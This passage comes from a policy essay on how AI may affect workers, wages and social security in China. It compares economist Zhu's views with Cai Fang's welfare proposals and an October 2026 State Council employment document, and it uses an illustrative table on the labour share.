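Employees are also harder to treat as tools when the law lets them contest a dismissal or withhold their data. Caixin's digest mentions a Hangzhou court that awarded a worker 261,000 yuan (about $38,300) after an employer used AI as grounds for a 40% pay cut and dismissal. It also cites a Beijing lawyer, Song Xiaoran, who says that training AI on employees' data goes beyond normal personnel management and needs their explicit authorisation.

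### Do people direct the tools?

An obvious answer to Zhu is that people give the models their tasks and gain from the results. Even an AI agent that runs alone for a whole day is working towards a goal that a person set. Gardels reports in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'* that Autor thinks nurses, designers and production managers can use AI to draw on expertise that once belonged only to doctors and other specialists. That would make their work more valuable and raise their pay. Zhu's own description of large models as an aid to the human brain fits this view better than it fits the idea that people become the models' tools.

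This is a good answer to the broad question of whether humanity will become a tool. It is weaker for particular workers, because the people who direct a model are often not the people who work under it. The gains also may not reach workers. Caixin's digest cites a World Economic Forum survey of 10,000 executives, of whom 44.6% expected AI to increase profits and only 12.1% expected it to raise wages. In *AI 'collusion' forcing down wages a bigger threat than job-stealing robots*, Yang reports a warning from Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist of the International Labour Organization, that algorithms could quietly erode wages and safety at work, which can happen even if no one loses their job.

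Employers also have little reason to pay a person to guide a model that does the task just as well alone.

This weakens both the answer to Zhu and his question. If more capable models need less human help, then as models improve, people would go from serving them to losing their jobs and perhaps becoming obsolete. People are most likely to become tool-persons while models are good enough to organise work but cannot do all of it. That period could be long in physical jobs such as care and delivery, where software can already plan the day but robots are still too clumsy or too expensive. In those jobs the machine would do the thinking and people would do the physical work, the reverse of what Zhu expected in March.

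## Income, social security and the organisation of work

Zhu gave most of his practical advice in the March 2023 interview, and little of it was about people who lose their jobs. He wanted laws that keep up with technology, more entrepreneurs, patient investors and a faster route through education. All but the call for entrepreneurs came in answer to questions about the risks of ChatGPT and how China could catch up in AI. His proposals may still help workers, mostly indirectly.

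### Law, investment and education

Zhu made his remark about law in reply to a question from Xia and Xie about academic cheating, misuse of the technology and risks to public opinion. He did not mention labour law. The principle extends easily to work, since an employee whose pay falls because of AI needs a rule that a court can apply. But an up-to-date law can still favour the employer, and Zhu does not say what he wants the law to protect.

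Zhu wanted the state to guide investors towards patience, and warned that those who demand profits too early can force a company to change direction when it is close to succeeding. Patient investment could help workers if it keeps a young company alive until it opens a new field and hires people. That hiring is doubtful, though, because the company can buy AI instead.

The labour economist Cai Fang, who thinks AI has already begun to displace less-skilled workers, gives a reason to expect that. In a June 2026 article, translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (2026), he points out that companies benefit immediately from replacing workers, whereas the benefits of creating jobs arrive later and often go to society. He wants public policy to pay companies in advance for some of those benefits, an incentive Zhu does not suggest.

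Zhu thought China had to accelerate to close the gap with the West, and that it should push AI applications hard so that demand from them would advance the underlying technology. This advice could speed up job losses, because companies that adopt AI sooner can replace staff sooner.

Zhu wanted to shorten the time it takes to train first-rate scientists and engineers. He said that few of OpenAI's founders had gone all the way from a bachelor's degree to postdoctoral research, and that people in their twenties had led the semiconductor revolution. The founders of one company are weak evidence, and several of them, including Ilya Sutskever, had doctorates. A better argument, which he does not make, is that spending ten years acquiring skills is risky if they go out of date quickly. But people will then need to retrain later, which he does not discuss.

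Cai comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. His 2024 essay *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* proposes that free education should last much longer and begin at age three or four, when children best develop abilities such as empathy. In 2026 he added that the government should be the main funder of lifelong training, with no arbitrary limit on how often a worker can receive it.

Cai's plan offers something to a 50-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job, while Zhu's offers very little. She is too old for a faster degree and probably has no capital to invest. She could start a business, but most people in her position will not. Other people's businesses may create new jobs, but Cai notes that these usually go to different people from those who lost the old ones, often from a different generation.

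### Worldcoin and basic income

In *人工智能大模型* (June 2023), Zhu described Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project with an explicit aim of sharing the benefits of AI. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it in 2020. Zhu reports its stated aims as fairer access to finance across the world, a private digital identity and more power for individuals in the age of AI. He adds that more than 1.5 million people had joined the test of its digital wallet by May 2023, and that it was available in over 80 countries or regions.

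He lists the project among the effects of large models, as an example of AI entering finance, and neither endorses nor criticises it. When the currency launched in July, a month after his article, its founders also called it a possible path to a basic income funded by AI. But a digital wallet only gives people access to finance. It does not provide an income, and the free coins are worth only what someone will pay for them.

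Zhu himself mentioned basic income in December 2023, in the last of his notes on reform, *中國經濟改革四十五年的思考札記*. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test. Zhu writes that some economists and politicians advocate it, that some countries have experimented with it, and that it may well set off a worldwide wave of economic reform. He does not recommend it, say how large it would be or how it would be funded, or present it as an answer to job losses from AI.

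In September 2026 National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper, published an interview with Zhu. According to the headline, handing out money can certainly lift consumption, but households' expectations also need attention. This concerns consumer spending, and a government can hand out money to raise spending without promising anyone a regular income.

In the interview and the two articles from 2023, Zhu does not discuss wages, the labour share, social insurance or working hours.

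### Who gets the gains?

To reach a conclusion about incomes, Zhu would need to explain how the gains from AI are divided. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) name two main ways in which AI affects inequality. Innovators, such as a model developer with few rivals, earn a surplus, and AI changes what the market pays for labour, capital and other inputs. For example, cheap machine translation may lower translators' pay while raising the price of the computing power it runs on.

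The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. It can fall even while wages rise. The table shows this with an example, not taken from Zhu, of an imaginary company whose 100 employees produce output worth 10 million yuan a year after subtracting the cost of materials. AI raises the value of this output to 15 million yuan.

| | Before AI | With AI, everyone stays | With AI, 20 people lose their jobs |
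|---|---|---|---|
| Output (million yuan) | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Pay per employee (yuan) | 60,000 | 66,000 | 60,000 |
| Total wages (million yuan) | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Owners' income (million yuan) | 4.0 | 8.4 | 10.2 |
| Labour share | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| Social insurance at 20% of wages (million yuan) | 1.2 | 1.32 | 0.96 |

If everyone stays, employees earn 10% more, but the owners' income more than doubles. Yin Yanhui, Miao Yan and Sun Xiangdong predict this pattern for China in *智能技术渗透、劳动力市场变革与技术红利释放* (2024) ("The spread of intelligent technology, labour market change and the technology dividend"). In their model, wages rise in the long run but the labour share keeps falling, so workers gain less than owners of capital. They use data on industrial robots, which may be a poor guide to how large models affect office work.

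Workers are worse off in the last column, although the company produces just as much. Which column is more realistic depends on more than the technology. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* ("How does progress in AI affect inequality?"), Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026) review the research and conclude that the effect on inequality depends on whether firms adopt AI, which tasks it replaces or improves, workers' skills, how firms reorganise, and institutions and markets. Zhu's forecasts mainly cover the first two of these factors.

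The distribution of income also depends on who owns the company. If the original 100 employees owned it in equal parts, each of them, including the 20 without a job, would receive 102,000 yuan as an owner in the case shown in the last column. Yicai's *AI时代，如何避免失业与财富集中？* (2026) ("How can we avoid unemployment and concentrated wealth in the age of AI?") reports that Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, has called for wider share ownership so that the wealth from AI reaches more people.

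In *人工智能发展、生产方式变化与全体人民共同富裕的实现* ("AI development, changes in production and common prosperity for all"), Chen Mingsheng (2024) argues from Marxist theory that automation will make publicly owned firms more competitive and gradually raise their share of the economy. He thinks it will also make a basic income, or something like it, necessary and affordable. So far private companies have developed most of the leading models, which is not what one would expect from his theory.

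Zhu came closest to the subject of ownership in a talk to listed companies in December 2026. Zhang Rui (2026), in *过剩资本是智能经济的根本推动力* ("Surplus capital is the basic driving force of the intelligent economy"), reports Zhu's argument that low interest rates after 2008 left more money than there were projects to invest it in, and that technology companies absorbed the surplus. According to Zhu, AI's share of global venture capital rose from 18% to 71% between 2023 and the first three quarters of 2026. He advised investors to share in the spillovers of innovation by spreading their money over indexes, themes and supply chains, an approach open only to people with money to invest.

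He also said that the scarce resources now are computing power, energy, talent and ideas, and he did not list ordinary labour. Since markets tend to pay well for what is scarce, this suggests that much of the gain will go to the owners of data centres and power plants and to a small number of sought-after people. Zhang's report does not include this conclusion or anything about wages.

Zhu explains how a few people can capture the gains from economic change, but he applies this explanation to China's reforms. In his December 2023 notes, he writes that incomes were equal and low before the reforms, and that from the 1990s capital and political power combined to create vested interests, which then distorted the reforms. If the same happened with AI, companies that gained from it could influence the rules for sharing those gains.

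### Benefits tied to a job

In the last column of the table, social insurance income falls by a fifth just as 20 people start to need support. Paying them their old wages would cost 1.2 million yuan, which is a quarter of the remaining employees' wages but about 12% of the owners' income. A system that relies on payroll contributions therefore puts the largest burden on those who have gained least.

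The company could also share the remaining work among all 100 people, each working four-fifths of the old hours. Bai Junfei, Zhu Qiubo and Luo Li (2026) propose planned cuts in statutory working hours in *人工智能的自学习能力、就业冲击与法定工作时间* ("AI's self-learning ability, its impact on jobs and statutory working hours"). They argue that AI threatens jobs more than earlier automation did because it can learn by itself. Their argument is theoretical. Shorter hours also do not determine whether workers or owners bear the cost. At the old hourly rate, each person would earn 48,000 yuan. Keeping everyone at 60,000 would cost the owners the same 1.2 million.

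Many people have no regular employer. Guo Jinhui (2026), in *AI抢饭碗还是造饭碗？* ("Is AI taking jobs or making them?"), quotes Yang Zhiming, a former vice-minister of human resources, who put the number of people working in delivery, ride-hailing, household services and similar jobs at 85 million in 2025. Their income often changes from month to month, and no employer reliably pays part of their pension contributions.

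Zhu mentions new forms of organisation only once, and they would make this problem bigger. In the note where he mentions basic income, he also writes that decentralised autonomous organisations are leading another kind of reform around the world. These are groups that put their management rules into software on a blockchain and run without central control. If a translator works for such a group, it is unclear who would contribute to her pension or pay her when she is ill, and Zhu doesn't discuss this.

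### Cai Fang's proposals

An unemployment office normally checks whether a claimant could find work, so that benefits go only to people in real need. In *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025) ("Social security in the age of AI"), Cai argues that this check will stop making sense. Because nobody can reliably predict which skills AI will replace, workers with the wrong skills aren't to blame, and it may be rational for them to retrain or wait. He concludes that benefits should reach more people with fewer conditions.

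In the June 2026 article he turned this into four changes to existing Chinese institutions:

- The minimum wage should move towards a living wage, which is high enough for a socially acceptable standard of life.
- The basic pension for urban and rural residents should go to all older people equally, without contributions or conditions.
- The minimum living allowance, China's main cash benefit for the poor, should cover more people and pay more.
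- Companies should have incentives to take on new social responsibilities, for example through charitable giving.

Cai treats basic income as a source of ideas for these reforms but does not call for adopting it in full. In 2024 he had gone further, suggesting that a rich enough society could redefine employment. An unpublished writer with no earnings could then count as employed and receive public money. That would give people an income and a recognised occupation even if there was no longer demand for their labour.

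Cai proposes paying for broader benefits by shifting spending from physical investment to people. He calculates that China's government social spending was 17.8% of GDP in 2020, about 71% of the average for countries with a GDP per person of $12,000 to $30,000. He also defends what he calls "distribute first, help growth", an idea that economists have usually distrusted. The government would borrow against the higher productivity it expects from AI and spend the money on welfare now. This would help growth because households would consume more if they were better protected and produce more if they were better educated.

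This is the riskiest part of his plan. If the productivity gains come late, or go mainly to companies that the government cannot or will not tax, the debt remains. Cai also does not say how large the new pension would be, which mostly determines its cost.

### The State Council's opinion of October 2026

The Chinese government has taken up some of the same problems more cautiously. In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a policy document on AI and employment. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarises it as 18 tasks in six areas. The full text, which Yicai published in *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026) ("State Council office: open new areas for AI employment"), includes these measures for workers:

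- Companies should introduce AI first where labour is short or the work is dangerous, and more carefully in labour-intensive industries.
- The government encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs.
- Officials must assess the risk to jobs when they review AI projects that need market-access approval and could have a large effect on employment.
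- Insured people who lose their jobs should receive their unemployment benefits on time and in full.
- More people without a regular employer should join the employees' pension scheme, and more platform workers should have insurance against injury at work.

Some of the 18 tasks resemble Zhu's proposals. The General Office wants state investment funds to support AI companies. It also wants loans for those that create jobs and help for people who start businesses. The General Office differs from Zhu on speed, since he wanted China to accelerate AI applications and did not make an exception for industries with many workers.

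The document leaves out Cai's main proposals. A courier who joins the employees' pension scheme still has to pay contributions, whereas Cai would give older people a non-contributory basic pension. The task on income distribution covers pay systems for people who work in AI, rewards for highly qualified staff and guidance on minimum pay for skilled workers. It also encourages companies to support public-interest AI and open-source communities, so that more workers can benefit from the technology. It contains no new tax on AI profits and no transfer to people whose jobs disappear.

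Much of the language is also weak. The job-risk assessment is required for some projects, but the buffer period is voluntary, and the document does not specify how long it should last or what workers should be paid during it. A company that adopts AI mainly to cut its wage bill has little reason to offer a buffer period.
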